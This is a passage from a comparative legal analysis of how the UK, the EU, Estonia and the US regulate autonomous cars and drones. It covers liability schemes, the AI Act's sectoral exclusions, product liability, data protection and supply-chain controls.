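The two designs differ less in how they treat injured people than in how they treat supervisors. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, people hurt by a car that was driving itself do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The car's insurer pays them and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident.

Aviation law already had strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty, an airline is strictly liable, up to a limit, when a passenger is killed or injured. Under British law, an aircraft's owner or long-term lessee is strictly liable for damage to people and property on the ground. The Commission expected both regimes to keep working for drones. Some respondents worried that the minimum compensation for passengers might become too low, but they wanted governments to update the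 treaty for all aircraft rather than write a special rule for uncrewed ones. The Commission urged the British government to start discussing an update with ICAO.

Parliament had to create a new compensation system for self-driving cars because ordinary road claims depend on a driver's fault. Existing aviation law gave a similar result for aircraft without a pilot, because claims for injury or damage on the ground already did not depend on a pilot's fault and so still largely worked.

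### Institutions or technology

The Commission had finished its car report before it started on aircraft, and it said it was considering what it could borrow, so it cannot have overlooked the user-in-charge. The same body still designed the two schemes differently, which counts against the idea that drone and car rules differ only because different people draft them.

But technology didn't clearly cause the difference either. None of the four reasons for rejecting a flight supervisor depends on how drones fly. Two concern existing law, one is the difficulty of separating two roles, and one is the shortage of experience.

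Existing law better explains why the reformers treated cars and aircraft differently. Aviation already had operators, remote pilots, accident investigators and drone regulations that the Law Commission considered fit for purpose on the whole. The Commission said in its impact assessment (Law Commission, 2026) that older aviation law "does not map neatly" onto uncrewed flight, but it could fill the gaps without replacing the framework. Road law made no company responsible for how a car drives, so the Commissions had to create that role. This fits path dependence well, because the same reformers built on whatever each field already had.

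International law also mattered, though probably less for parcel drones than for airliners. The Commission advised waiting for ICAO's changes to the international rules, due by 2030, before writing detailed rules on dangerous goods in the highest-risk drone category, because separate British rules would be counter-productive. But it recommended that hijacking should cover someone who seizes an aircraft by hacking it from the ground, in line with a 2010 protocol that Britain has signed but not ratified.

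Cars, like aircraft, are subject to treaties. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which Britain ratified in 2018, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in July 2022 lets an automated driving system meet this requirement if the system complies with national law. ICAO's members have made no equivalent change for aircraft without a pilot, so the Commission had more freedom with cars.

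The two reviews also had different sponsors. A unit set up to prepare for self-driving vehicles requested the car review, and the aviation regulator helped to commission the aircraft review. The Commission works independently but agrees its terms of reference in advance, and for aircraft its task was to find gaps, uncertainties and barriers in the existing framework. A body looking for gaps is less likely to propose a new structure. There is no evidence that either sponsor dictated the results.

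Britain is a single comparison in which several things changed at once. It is fairly good evidence that giving both subjects to one drafter isn't enough to produce one law. It doesn't show what a drafter would do if free to choose, because the Commission never was. The aviation rules are also only recommendations. The government was due to give an interim response within six months of the report and a full one within a year, and it could still create a flight supervisor.

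Product liability shows most clearly how the Commission handles law that is not divided by industry. People injured by a defective drone or car can sue its maker for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and both kinds of claim apply to products in general. According to the law firm Weightmans, the Commission already thought at the consultation stage that any review should cover all emerging technologies. In its final report, it left the subject to a separate project, which began in 2025 and will apply to every sector. The Commission thus kept claims against manufacturers in general law, just as it kept the pilot's duties in aviation law. The EU has updated its own general product liability law.

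## How the EU AI Act came to exclude cars and drones

Britain had the same reformers work on the rules for cars and aircraft and still ended up with two schemes. The European Union went further with the AI Act of 2024, a single law that covers AI in almost every industry but leaves cars and drones outside most of its rules. No government has attempted a larger cross-sector law on AI, so the Act is the main evidence on whether such a law can work for machines that move by themselves.

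The software that drives a car can be a high-risk AI system under the Act, but its maker has almost none of the duties that normally come with that label. Summaries of the Act often say that it doesn't apply to cars, which isn't quite right.

### What makes an AI component high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces or keeping road traffic systems safe. Article 6(1) covers products and matters more for cars and drones. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) divide it into two conditions. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I. That law must also require an outside body to check the product (third-party conformity assessment).

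A component can qualify as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. A carmaker might sell lane assistance as a comfort feature, but the Commission treats it as a possible safety component because a fault could steer the car into another vehicle. The same reasoning covers AI that saves fuel in a household gas appliance if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, but not software that only learns when to turn the heating on. AI that aims a crop sprayer could qualify because it might overlook someone standing nearby, whereas AI on a drone that only forecasts yields normally wouldn't.

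The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. ERTICO, a European network for transport technology, interprets this as separating driver comfort from safety-critical controls. But the definition still covers components whose failure is dangerous, so lane assistance would probably still qualify. The trade unions' worry that the new wording might leave out AI-supported braking also seems overstated, since emergency brakes are meant to prevent harm.

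The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data, and keep technical documents and automatic logs. The maker must give users enough information, make human oversight possible, and reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker must also put quality management in place, monitor the system after sale, and report serious incidents.

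### The two lists in Annex I

Annex I lists laws in two sections. Section A now contains eleven, including laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, recreational boats and medical devices. High-risk AI systems in products covered by these laws must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B contains laws on cars, motorcycles, tractors, marine equipment, railways, aviation security and drones. Machinery was added to it in July 2026.

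Under Article 2(2), "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply" to high-risk systems in Section B products. Article 6(1) is the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. The new Article 60a lets governments allow tests in real conditions. Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws, and Articles 110 to 112 deal with consumer lawsuits, systems already in use and reviews of the Act. None of these articles contains the maker's duties described above.

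The Annex's entry for drones, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to the EU's main aviation regulation "where it concerns unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and equipment" for remote control. The entry covers the design, production and sale of drones, but not their use. It doesn't mention crewed aircraft, so on a literal reading Article 6(1) could make a parcel drone's software high-risk but not an airliner's. This omission matters less than it seems, because the Act's amendments to aviation law also apply to AI safety components in crewed aircraft.

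Under those amendments, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes new sector rules on AI safety components, but the Commission doesn't have to copy them into those rules. The existing authorities keep their powers.

The two lists produce some strange results. AI that controls a lift door may have to comply with the Act directly, while AI that drives a car does not. AI that keeps a road junction's traffic system safe may be high-risk under Annex III and have to comply from December 2027, but a driverless car passing through the junction is exempt. The exemption in Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems, so a chatbot in the car's dashboard would still be subject to the Act's rule that people should know when they are talking to a machine.

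### Why the 2021 proposal left transport out

The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 named transport as a sector where high-risk AI was likely. The exclusion was already in the Commission's original proposal for the Act, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), published that April. The proposal listed eight laws on vehicles, aviation, shipping and railways, and applied only the Act's review clause to products covered by those laws.

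The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposed AI Act, compared a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and several versions of a single law. The Commission chose a single law with binding requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary codes for other AI. It also had to fit that law with existing product safety law, which the EU writes in two ways.

Since 1985 the EU has mostly used what it calls the New Approach, in which legislators set broad safety requirements and European standards bodies work out the technical details. More than 20 sectors now work like this, including toys and medical devices. Transport still follows the Old Approach, in which the law itself contains detailed technical requirements. The Commission attributed this to public policy and to a reliance on international traditions and agreements that the EU cannot change alone.

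The second reason is a good one for cars and large aircraft. Many European car rules come from the UN vehicle forum, whose members recognise one another's approvals, and airliners depend on ICAO's standards. If the EU added its own technical requirements for AI, a car approved in Japan might no longer be accepted in Europe. It is a weaker reason to exempt makers from general duties such as keeping records, which are unlikely to conflict with a foreign approval.

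International aviation rules are a poor reason to exclude small drones, since ICAO leaves their domestic flights to national governments. The European Union also modelled its rules for selling drones in the "open" category on the New Approach, the framework it uses for products such as toys. Small drones are nevertheless in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, apparently because their rules come under the aviation regulation. Path dependence explains this better than any difference in danger or technology.

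The Commission also thought existing law already did much of what was needed. It described product safety law as technology-neutral and concerned with the safety of the finished product. It pointed out that from July 2022 carmakers would have to assess the risks of automated vehicles, including risks linked to AI, and manage them throughout the vehicle's life.

The car industry's reaction to the proposal was fairly positive. According to Just Auto's *CLEPA welcomes EC AI initiative*, the car suppliers' association expected all new vehicles to contain AI by 2030 and thought a suitable law could give companies more certainty and strengthen consumer trust. Josianne Cutajar, who drafted the transport committee's opinion for the European Parliament (2022), supported a risk-based law across industries but wanted sector law to take precedence in transport. The exclusion therefore had support from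 people who favoured the Act.

### Drones that may still fall under Section A

The exclusion is less clear-cut for drones than for cars because several EU product laws can apply to one drone, and some of those laws are in Section A.

Radio equipment law can apply to drones that don't need certification. *When Is a Safety Component of Radio Equipment a High-Risk AI System*, a post by four lawyers on Inside Privacy written before the 2026 amendment, lists drones that use AI to avoid obstacles or land in an emergency among the devices that might be affected. But the rest of its analysis suggests that radio law would not make these functions high-risk, because makers can assess physical safety themselves. Radio law can require an outside check for matters such as network protection, privacy and fraud, so AI that protects a drone's data might be high-risk.

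Even that depends on whether the law "requires" an outside check that a maker can avoid by following official technical standards in full, and lawyers disagreed about this. The European Commission said in its draft guidelines that a maker's choice of procedure doesn't change the risk class. This would bring more radio equipment under the Act, although the guidelines also exclude interests beyond health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the efficient use of radio frequencies.

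Toy drones are a more likely case. In the European Union, drones that count as toys must meet toy safety law, which is in Section A, as well as drone law. AI that stops a toy drone's rotors when a child's hand comes near clearly has a safety function, so it would be high-risk if toy law required an outside check.

Until July 2026, AI that kept a drone's loading arm away from a warehouse worker might also have come under Section A through machinery law. *UAS intended to be operated in the 'open' category*, a chapter of the EU's drone product rules, requires drones that aren't toys to meet machinery law only for risks unrelated to flight safety. That possibility ended when machinery moved to Section B.

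Aviation law also covers all these drones, which puts them in Section B. Article 2(2) limits the duties for AI "related to products covered by" the laws in that section, so on a literal reading the exclusion applies. One could argue instead that the relevant list should be the one that made the AI high-risk in the first place, and the Act does not expressly address products on both lists. If any drones still fall under Section A, they are probably few, and mostly toys.

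The Act applies more clearly to other uses of drones. A police drone that identifies people by their faces could be high-risk under Annex III, which Article 2(2) doesn't affect. The law firm Hannes Snellman similarly advises companies to start with a system's intended purpose, because the sector alone doesn't determine which rules apply.

*Drone Regulation and AI Law*, a study in *Air and Space Law* from when the EU was still developing its AI rules, compares drone rules with the general AI framework to find contradictions, overlaps and gaps. It finds that drone rules deal with AI only indirectly, for example by allowing autonomous flights, and that the AI framework applies to drone activities without mentioning them. The final Act fits this description fairly well, since its exclusion names drones as products but doesn't mention drone activities.

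### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to postpone rules that nobody was ready to apply and to simplify others. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) set out amendments in March 2026. At that point, the title of the Commission's proposal still mentioned only the AI Act and the aviation regulation. The law adopted in July also amends the Machinery Regulation, so legislators seem to have added that change during negotiations.

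After the amendment, the high-risk requirements reach products in different ways:

| Product | Section before July 2026 | Section now | How the requirements reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys and lifts | A | A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices | A | A | Directly, from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits duties that device law already covers |
| Machinery | A | B | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
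| Cars | B | B | The Commission takes them into account in new vehicle rules, with no deadline |
| Drones | B | B | The Commission takes them into account in new aviation rules, with no deadline |

Machinery now has the same formal status as cars and drones, but the European Union gave the Commission a much stricter task for machinery. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, and they must provide a level of protection consistent with the Act. Parliament or the Council can block the new rules, usually within two months.

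For cars and drones, the Commission need only consider the high-risk requirements, and it doesn't have to consider the provisions on quality management and incident reports. Section B therefore contains a strong and a weak version of the sectoral approach, and lawmakers applied the weak one to cars and drones.

The official reason for moving machinery was that the two laws might overlap, which Ebers had also criticised. Some of the machinery industry lobbied for the change and trade unions opposed it. In 2021 the Commission had decided which sectors to exclude based on how their laws were written, but that reason doesn't apply to machinery, because machinery law follows the New Approach. By 2026 legislators were willing to move a sector because its companies faced two sets of rules.

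Medical device law also covers much of the same ground as the AI Act, so if overlap were enough, medical devices might have moved too. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving them to Section B as part of a separate revision of medical device law. But the Omnibus left them in Section A, and its recitals give no reason for treating the two industries differently.

Device makers did get some relief. The Commission must decide by August 2027 which duplicate duties to limit. Under certain conditions, organisations that already inspect medical devices may also assess high-risk AI in those devices for 18 months before needing a separate designation under the Act.

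The change for aviation was smaller. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendment, says that seven articles of the aviation regulation gained the same paragraph about taking the requirements into account. These articles cover areas such as flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The articles on drones already had it, so the correction didn't change the rules for drones.

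The car industry gained more from the provision on testing. According to the proposal published by the Council of the EU, wider real-world testing would benefit key European industries such as carmaking. Article 60a now lets a member state allow tests of high-risk AI in Section B products if it adopts detailed conditions and notifies the Commission first. The tests are meant to show whether the AI meets the Act's high-risk requirements, even though the Act doesn't oblige these products to meet them.

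Carmakers don't yet have full access to the Act's regulatory sandboxes, because the sandbox articles apply to Section B products only once sector law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. This gives carmakers a small reason to want those requirements in vehicle law.

ERTICO's summary of the amendment lists vehicle safety components among the products that must meet the high-risk obligations from August 2028. This conflicts with Article 2(2). The August 2028 date is for Section A products, and cars have no date for meeting those obligations.

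### What aviation and vehicle regulators have done

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020, well before the law required it to consider the AI Act, and later issued guidance on machine learning. Aviation engineers normally show that every piece of software carries out a written requirement. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers cannot trace each part of it to a requirement. EASA's answer was "learning assurance", which means checking how developers chose the data, trained the model and tested the result. This is close to the Act's requirement on data quality, but EASA adapted it to the way aviation already approves software.

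In November 2025 EASA issued its first regulatory proposal on AI and opened a three-month consultation. According to Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety*, the proposal focuses on trustworthy, data-driven systems and covers uses from basic assistance to teams of humans and AI. Experts warned that adapting to the proposal could require significant investment.

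The proposal doesn't cover AI that acts without a human. EASA's scale has a further level for such AI, which would probably include an autonomous drone that deals with unforeseen emergencies by itself. So far, EASA has made more progress on systems that help a pilot or controller than on the drones that make a shared law attractive.

Vehicle regulators have had less time to take the Act's requirements into account, because the duty to do so has applied only since 27 July 2026. In *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles* (2023), the lawyer Nils Lölfing expected several of these requirements to reach cars through the Commission's type-approval rules. The main rules for fully automated cars date from 2022, two years before the Act.

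EU vehicle law already covers some of what the AI Act requires. The audits, monitoring and safety reports in the 2022 rules resemble several of the Act's duties, and other EU vehicle law requires automated cars to record data. These rules focus on how the whole vehicle behaves, so the AI Act's main addition would probably be requirements on the quality of training data. If a car's software learned from too few pictures of people in wheelchairs, a data rule might reveal the problem before a road test did.

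The Commission will probably have to revise the 2022 rules soon, because it has promised to lift the limit of 1,500 cars of each type a year. The revision would be an early test of whether the duty makes any difference, and a new requirement on training data would be good evidence that it does.

### The Act against the four tests

A workable cross-sector rule has to cover both machines, be specific enough to check, have a capable enforcer and survive politically.

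The Act's definitions are fairly technology-neutral. Lane-keeping software in a car and obstacle avoidance in a drone can both meet its definition of a safety component. Its definition of AI depends on whether a system infers from its input how to produce an output, not on whether a human can intervene, which is where drone law and car law disagree. A drone whose software follows a fixed route might therefore fall outside the definition, although Ebers reads it broadly enough to include some deterministic programs. But the Act's duties cover neither cars nor, with a few possible exceptions, drones, so in practice it fails the test of technology neutrality.

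The Act's requirements are also hard to check as written. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, but the Act doesn't specify how accurate that is. European car rules include a numerical target for deaths, and SORA specifies how much evidence a drone operator needs at each level of risk. The AI Act relies on technical standards to provide this detail, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. With only the Act's text, an inspector could check whether a maker kept logs but would struggle to decide whether a car was accurate enough.

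The Act relies largely on existing bodies for enforcement. The 2026 amendment added codes for the organisations that assess products before sale. These organisations must state which product laws they work under and which kinds of AI they can assess, such as systems that process images or learn from their environment. An organisation that checks lifts might need one code for lifts and another for image processing. This is a sensible way to combine knowledge of a sector with knowledge of AI, and it suggests that a cross-sector law still needs sector expertise. Cars and drones have no product codes because the codes refer only to Section A.

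Lawmakers have narrowed the AI Act's scope twice. They exempted cars and drones from its main duties before passing it, and moved machinery out two years later, before the product rules had applied to any machine. Medical devices could be next. However, the 2026 amendment kept the Act's requirements as the benchmark for machinery, which suggests that legislators did not want to abandon them.

The exclusion of cars and drones came from the way European law was organised and from its links to international agreements. It is good evidence that a cross-sector law is hard to fit onto established industries. It is weaker evidence about whether a drone maker and a carmaker could both follow the same rules on, for example, logs or training data, because nobody tried applying one set of duties to both.

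### Common content in separate laws

A more favourable reading is that the Act succeeded by setting common requirements that other laws can adopt. It then matters little whether a carmaker's duties come from the Act or from type-approval rules, as long as the duties are similar. The guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* takes this view of machinery, describing the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped. The preamble to the amendment goes further, stating that the laws in Section B will "in due course" incorporate corresponding requirements.

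This would be close to the multi-level legislation that Koops recommended. It would also avoid several problems with a single code, since aviation inspectors would still approve drones and the EU could keep its car rules consistent with the UN's. A pedestrian could expect car and drone makers to have considered the same weaknesses in AI, such as biased data or vulnerability to attack.

The machinery provisions support this reading best, because they specify what the Commission must carry over and when. The evidence from aviation is encouraging but incomplete. EASA's interest in machine learning began before the Act, so the Act doesn't fully explain it. For cars, the argument depends almost entirely on what the Commission does next.

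The wording also gives the Commission a lot of room. To take a requirement into account, the Commission probably has to consider it and have a reason for departing from it, but doesn't have to adopt it. It could decide that existing vehicle tests already deal with accuracy, or that training data is too difficult to audit. Two sets of officials could do this honestly and still write quite different rules for cars and drones, so basing both on the same requirements would not guarantee the same protection. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving cars and drones the same duty and deadline they gave machinery, while leaving the technical details and enforcement to the sectors.

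The study in *Air and Space Law* also considers whether drone rules can help regulate AI more generally. Their graded treatment of risk would probably help. Under the AI Act, a product's safety component is either high-risk or not, and Ebers objects that such fixed categories don't match the actual danger. SORA instead grades the risk of each flight. With a similar scale, the AI Act could require less evidence from a toy maker than from a surgical robot maker, even when both products contain high-risk AI.

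## Cross-sector rules that reached both machines

The AI Act's main duties don't apply to cars or drones, but some other general laws do. A person hurt by a parcel drone or a driverless van can sue the maker under the same EU directive. Under data protection law, authorities can act against the company responsible for the cameras on either machine. Both laws apply without a special section on drones or cars.

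### The Product Liability Directive

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces them for products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The manufacturer has to pay even if it was careful, as long as the injured person proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

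Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers used to argue about whether software counted as a product. The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The preamble, in the version prepared for signature, adds that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, any recall, and the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive also covers companies that build a product for their own commercial use, as drone and robotaxi companies often do.

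### A drone claim and a car claim

Suppose a 12 kg delivery drone in Germany relies on a mobile data connection. The connection drops, and the drone comes down in a garden instead of flying home. It breaks a woman's arm and her greenhouse roof.

She can sue the drone's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. The manufacturer isn't responsible for the mobile network, because the preamble doesn't treat internet access as part of the product. But a product that relies on internet access and becomes unsafe without it can be defective, so her claim would concern how the drone responded to losing the connection.

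She probably doesn't know what went wrong inside the drone. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as flight logs, while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the drone was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, which seems likely when a delivery drone lands on a greenhouse. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

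If she wins, she can recover her medical costs, her lost income and the cost of the greenhouse roof. Compensation for pain depends on national law. The delivery company can't use the directive to claim for the lost drone, because the directive excludes damage to the defective product itself.

She might first claim against the delivery company, since German law already makes a drone's keeper liable even without fault. The company's insurer could then take over her claim and pursue the manufacturer. *Transformative technologies (AI) challenges and principles of regulation* (2024) reports a general tendency towards strict liability for technologies used in public spaces, such as drones and self-driving cars. Germany fits this pattern, so the directive may have less effect there on whether bystanders are compensated than on which company finally pays.

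For the car claim, suppose a carmaker sells a driverless taxi in 2027 with a live traffic data service that another company runs. In 2029 the data don't show that a lane is closed, and the taxi swerves late and hits a cyclist.

The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. Its preamble gives the example of traffic data supplied continuously to a navigation system. The carmaker can therefore be liable even if another company made the mistake, and so can the data company.

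Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. The carmaker couldn't use that defence here, because it doesn't apply to defects caused by connected services, software updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. The directive treats the taxi as within the carmaker's control as long as the carmaker can still send it updates. The court could reduce the compensation if the cyclist was partly at fault, but not because another driver was.

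Another defence may cause more trouble. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the manufacturer controlled the product. A carmaker could argue that nobody could have predicted how its software would react to a very unusual scene, a problem Calo called emergent behaviour. A court might answer that everyone knew the software was unpredictable. No court has yet decided this under the new directive.

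The two claims use the same articles, so the directive covers both machines and meets the first of the four tests. It still depends partly on sector law, however. A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, and most such requirements for drones and cars come from aviation and vehicle law.

The right to compensation also normally expires after ten years, and many cars last longer than that. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so it is unclear whether the directive would cover an injury during a test drive.

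EU countries must write the directive into national law. According to Januschewsky, Germany did so in October 2026, but five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. The directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or weaker rules within its scope, so the delay should affect the timing of Austria's rules more than their content.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

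In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive specifically for harm caused by AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts presume that an AI system caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Driving software can count as high-risk, so the proposal might have affected carmakers more than the AI Act does.

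A study for Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on software liability in general, partly to avoid different rules in different countries. The internal market committee considered any AI liability directive premature and unnecessary, and wanted Parliament to reject the proposal. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

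The announcement came soon after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), American opposition may have played a part, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

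Members of the European Parliament reopened the argument a year later. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would blame the manufacturer.

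Neither argument fits drones and cars very well. The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't set up a system to compensate injured people. The Product Liability Directive, however, already treats AI software that injures someone much as it would treat a charger. Narrower gaps remain, including discrimination, purely financial losses and harm during testing, which Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes as part of the current debate. Recent incidents involving AI agents have driven that debate more than drones or cars have.

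The Product Liability Directive's general scope partly explains why it survived while the AI proposal failed, but it also had the advantage of updating a law from 1985. The AI proposal would have changed how national courts handle fault-based claims, which differs between countries.

### Estonia's kratt law

Estonia considered an even broader "kratt law", which would have settled who is responsible when an algorithm causes harm. In Estonian folklore a *kratt* is a creature that helps people but has to be watched, and Estonians use the word for AI.

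Self-driving cars were central to the argument for Estonia's proposed law. Marten Kaevats, a government digital adviser, said existing traffic rules were not enough for driverless cars, which he regarded as robots on wheels. According to Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*, the law would also have affected smart refrigerators, toys and software that trades shares. A year into the debate, public opinion leaned towards a general law on algorithms over separate laws for each sector, according to Invest in Estonia's *AI and the Kratt momentum*.

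An autonomous bus drove around Tallinn in 2017, and IntelliNews' *Estonian AI law lags behind self-driving vehicles* reports that companies could test such vehicles with a safety operator on board while experts were still working on the law. Estonia could therefore manage its early tests with this simple condition, which weakened the case for passing the law quickly.

Estonia never enacted the general law. According to Nyman-Metcalf's *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, the government set up an expert group in March 2018 and commissioned a study from Tallinn University of Technology. In 2019 the study advised against a single comprehensive AI law because the issues were too different from one another and much of the technology was too immature to regulate meaningfully. The government gave up the idea when the European Commission announced plans for an AI regulation in 2021, and took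 part in negotiating that regulation instead.

The study's first reason is much the same as Ebers's objection that AI raises a loosely connected set of problems. But the Estonian case is weaker evidence against general laws than the study alone suggests, because the government dropped its plan in favour of a larger general law. The government also already preferred to cover technology in ordinary laws, and according to Nyman-Metcalf, Estonia has deliberately avoided separate laws for particular technologies since the late 1990s.

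### Cameras and data protection

Drones and self-driving cars both film people who haven't agreed to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an organisation handles information about identifiable people, whether the camera is on a car or a drone. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) states in *Drones y Protección de Datos* that the GDPR applies in full to personal data collected with a drone, whether the pilot is a professional or an amateur. This is slightly too broad, since the GDPR exempts purely private activities, but filming strangers in a public place often falls outside that exemption.

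One decided case concerns a test car with cameras that Volkswagen used in 2019 to train and test a system for preventing accidents. The cameras recorded the traffic around the car, partly so that engineers could analyse errors. Orrick's *EU Enforcement Update* (2022) recounts that Austrian police stopped the car near Salzburg.

The data protection authority of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen is based, fined the company €1.1 million in July 2022. The authority linked the violations to Volkswagen's use of an outside company for the drives (LfD Niedersachsen, *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen*, 2022). Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists four breached articles, which cover informing the people filmed, contracts with service providers, records of data processing, and assessing privacy risks beforehand. Volkswagen accepted the fine. The car had driver assistance and wasn't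 self-driving, but a company collecting video to train an automated driving system would face the same duties.

In the best-known drone case, the French Interior Ministry used police camera drones during the pandemic to check whether people were obeying the lockdown. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, sanctioned the ministry in January 2021. According to MediaLaws' *CNIL sanctions Ministry of Interior for unlawful use of drones*, no law authorised the flights, and the ministry blurred people's images only after collecting them. The ministry had also failed to send the CNIL its own assessment showing a high risk to people's rights.

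*France Bans Police Camera Drones Used to Enforce Lockdown* (Bloomberg, 2021) reports that the CNIL said it was enforcing a 2016 EU directive on police data, so this was not strictly a GDPR case. European data protection law is therefore also divided, but by who is filming and why. The directive would cover a police car with cameras as well as a police drone, and the GDPR would cover a carmaker's test car as well as a delivery company's drone. In both cases the authority also found fault with how the organisation had handled its privacy assessment. A company can write such an assessment for either machine without a separate rule.

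The duty to inform people is harder to apply to a moving camera. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on body cameras that ticket inspectors wear in Stockholm. Pingen (2026) explains in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* that the cameras recorded continuously and overwrote the footage unless an inspector kept it. Passengers must receive certain information immediately. According to the court's press release, *GDPR* (CJEU, 2025), the most important points can go on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easily accessible.

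A robotaxi could carry such a sign on its doors. A sign on a drone flying at 60 metres would be useless, so its operator might have to put up notices along the route or tell residents in advance. Each operator has to find its own way to meet the same duty.

A law based on the information collected also avoids the gaps Calo found in American drone privacy laws, whose coverage depends on the type of device.

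### The Cyber Resilience Act

If the same duties can apply to any camera, one might also expect common duties for any software that hackers could attack. Drones and self-driving cars both receive updates over the air and become dangerous if someone else takes control.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include most connected devices. Duties to report problems began on 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Regulating Autonomy*. Balling (2026), in *Bundestag stimmt über Gesetzentwurf zur Cybersicherheit ab*, reports that the German parliament scheduled a vote for October 2026 on the national law to implement the act.

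But the Act excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, so it doesn't apply to ordinary cars. Carmakers have cybersecurity duties under UN vehicle rules instead. The Act also excludes products certified under the main aviation regulation, so it covers small drones that need no certificate but not large certified ones.

As with the AI Act, legislators left products to an older approval system where one existed. Secure updates and strong passwords have little to do with whether a machine flies, so the exclusions seem to come from existing institutions rather than technical differences.

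### American controls on foreign technology

The United States has tried to keep foreign software and equipment out of both machines for reasons of national security. Officials worry that a foreign government could collect data from the vehicles or interfere with them remotely. Two agencies have acted on this concern using different powers:

| | Cars | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Department of Commerce | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |
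| Legal power | Banning certain technology transactions | Refusing to authorise radio equipment |
| Countries affected | China and Russia | Any foreign country |
| What the rule covers | Connectivity systems and automated driving software | Whole drones and their critical components |
| Start | Software from model year 2027, connectivity hardware from 2030 | New authorisations from 22 December 2025 |
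| Relief | Specific authorisations, and exemptions for repairs and warranty work | Exemptions for some approved and American-made drones, initially until 1 January 2027 |

Inside Unmanned Systems presents the car rule as a model for drones, because Commerce focused on a few systems and gave companies time to change suppliers. Elizabeth Cannon, who led the Commerce office responsible, said carmakers had asked for two years to replace software and were given one. They had much longer for hardware, which is harder to replace. Companies must also file a declaration of compliance at least 60 days before the first import or sale of a model year's vehicles.

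The drone rule is blunter than the Commerce rule for cars, since a new model from a French drone maker would normally be refused FCC authorisation, while a French car without Chinese or Russian technology would satisfy the Commerce rule. It is hard to find a technological reason for this difference. Drones that already had FCC authorisation can stay in use, so the restriction mainly affects new models.

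The Commerce Department could have regulated both drones and self-driving cars. It had planned its own restrictions on Chinese drones but withdrew the proposal in January 2026, after the FCC had acted. The government had two general powers available, and it used the FCC's for drones and Commerce's for cars.

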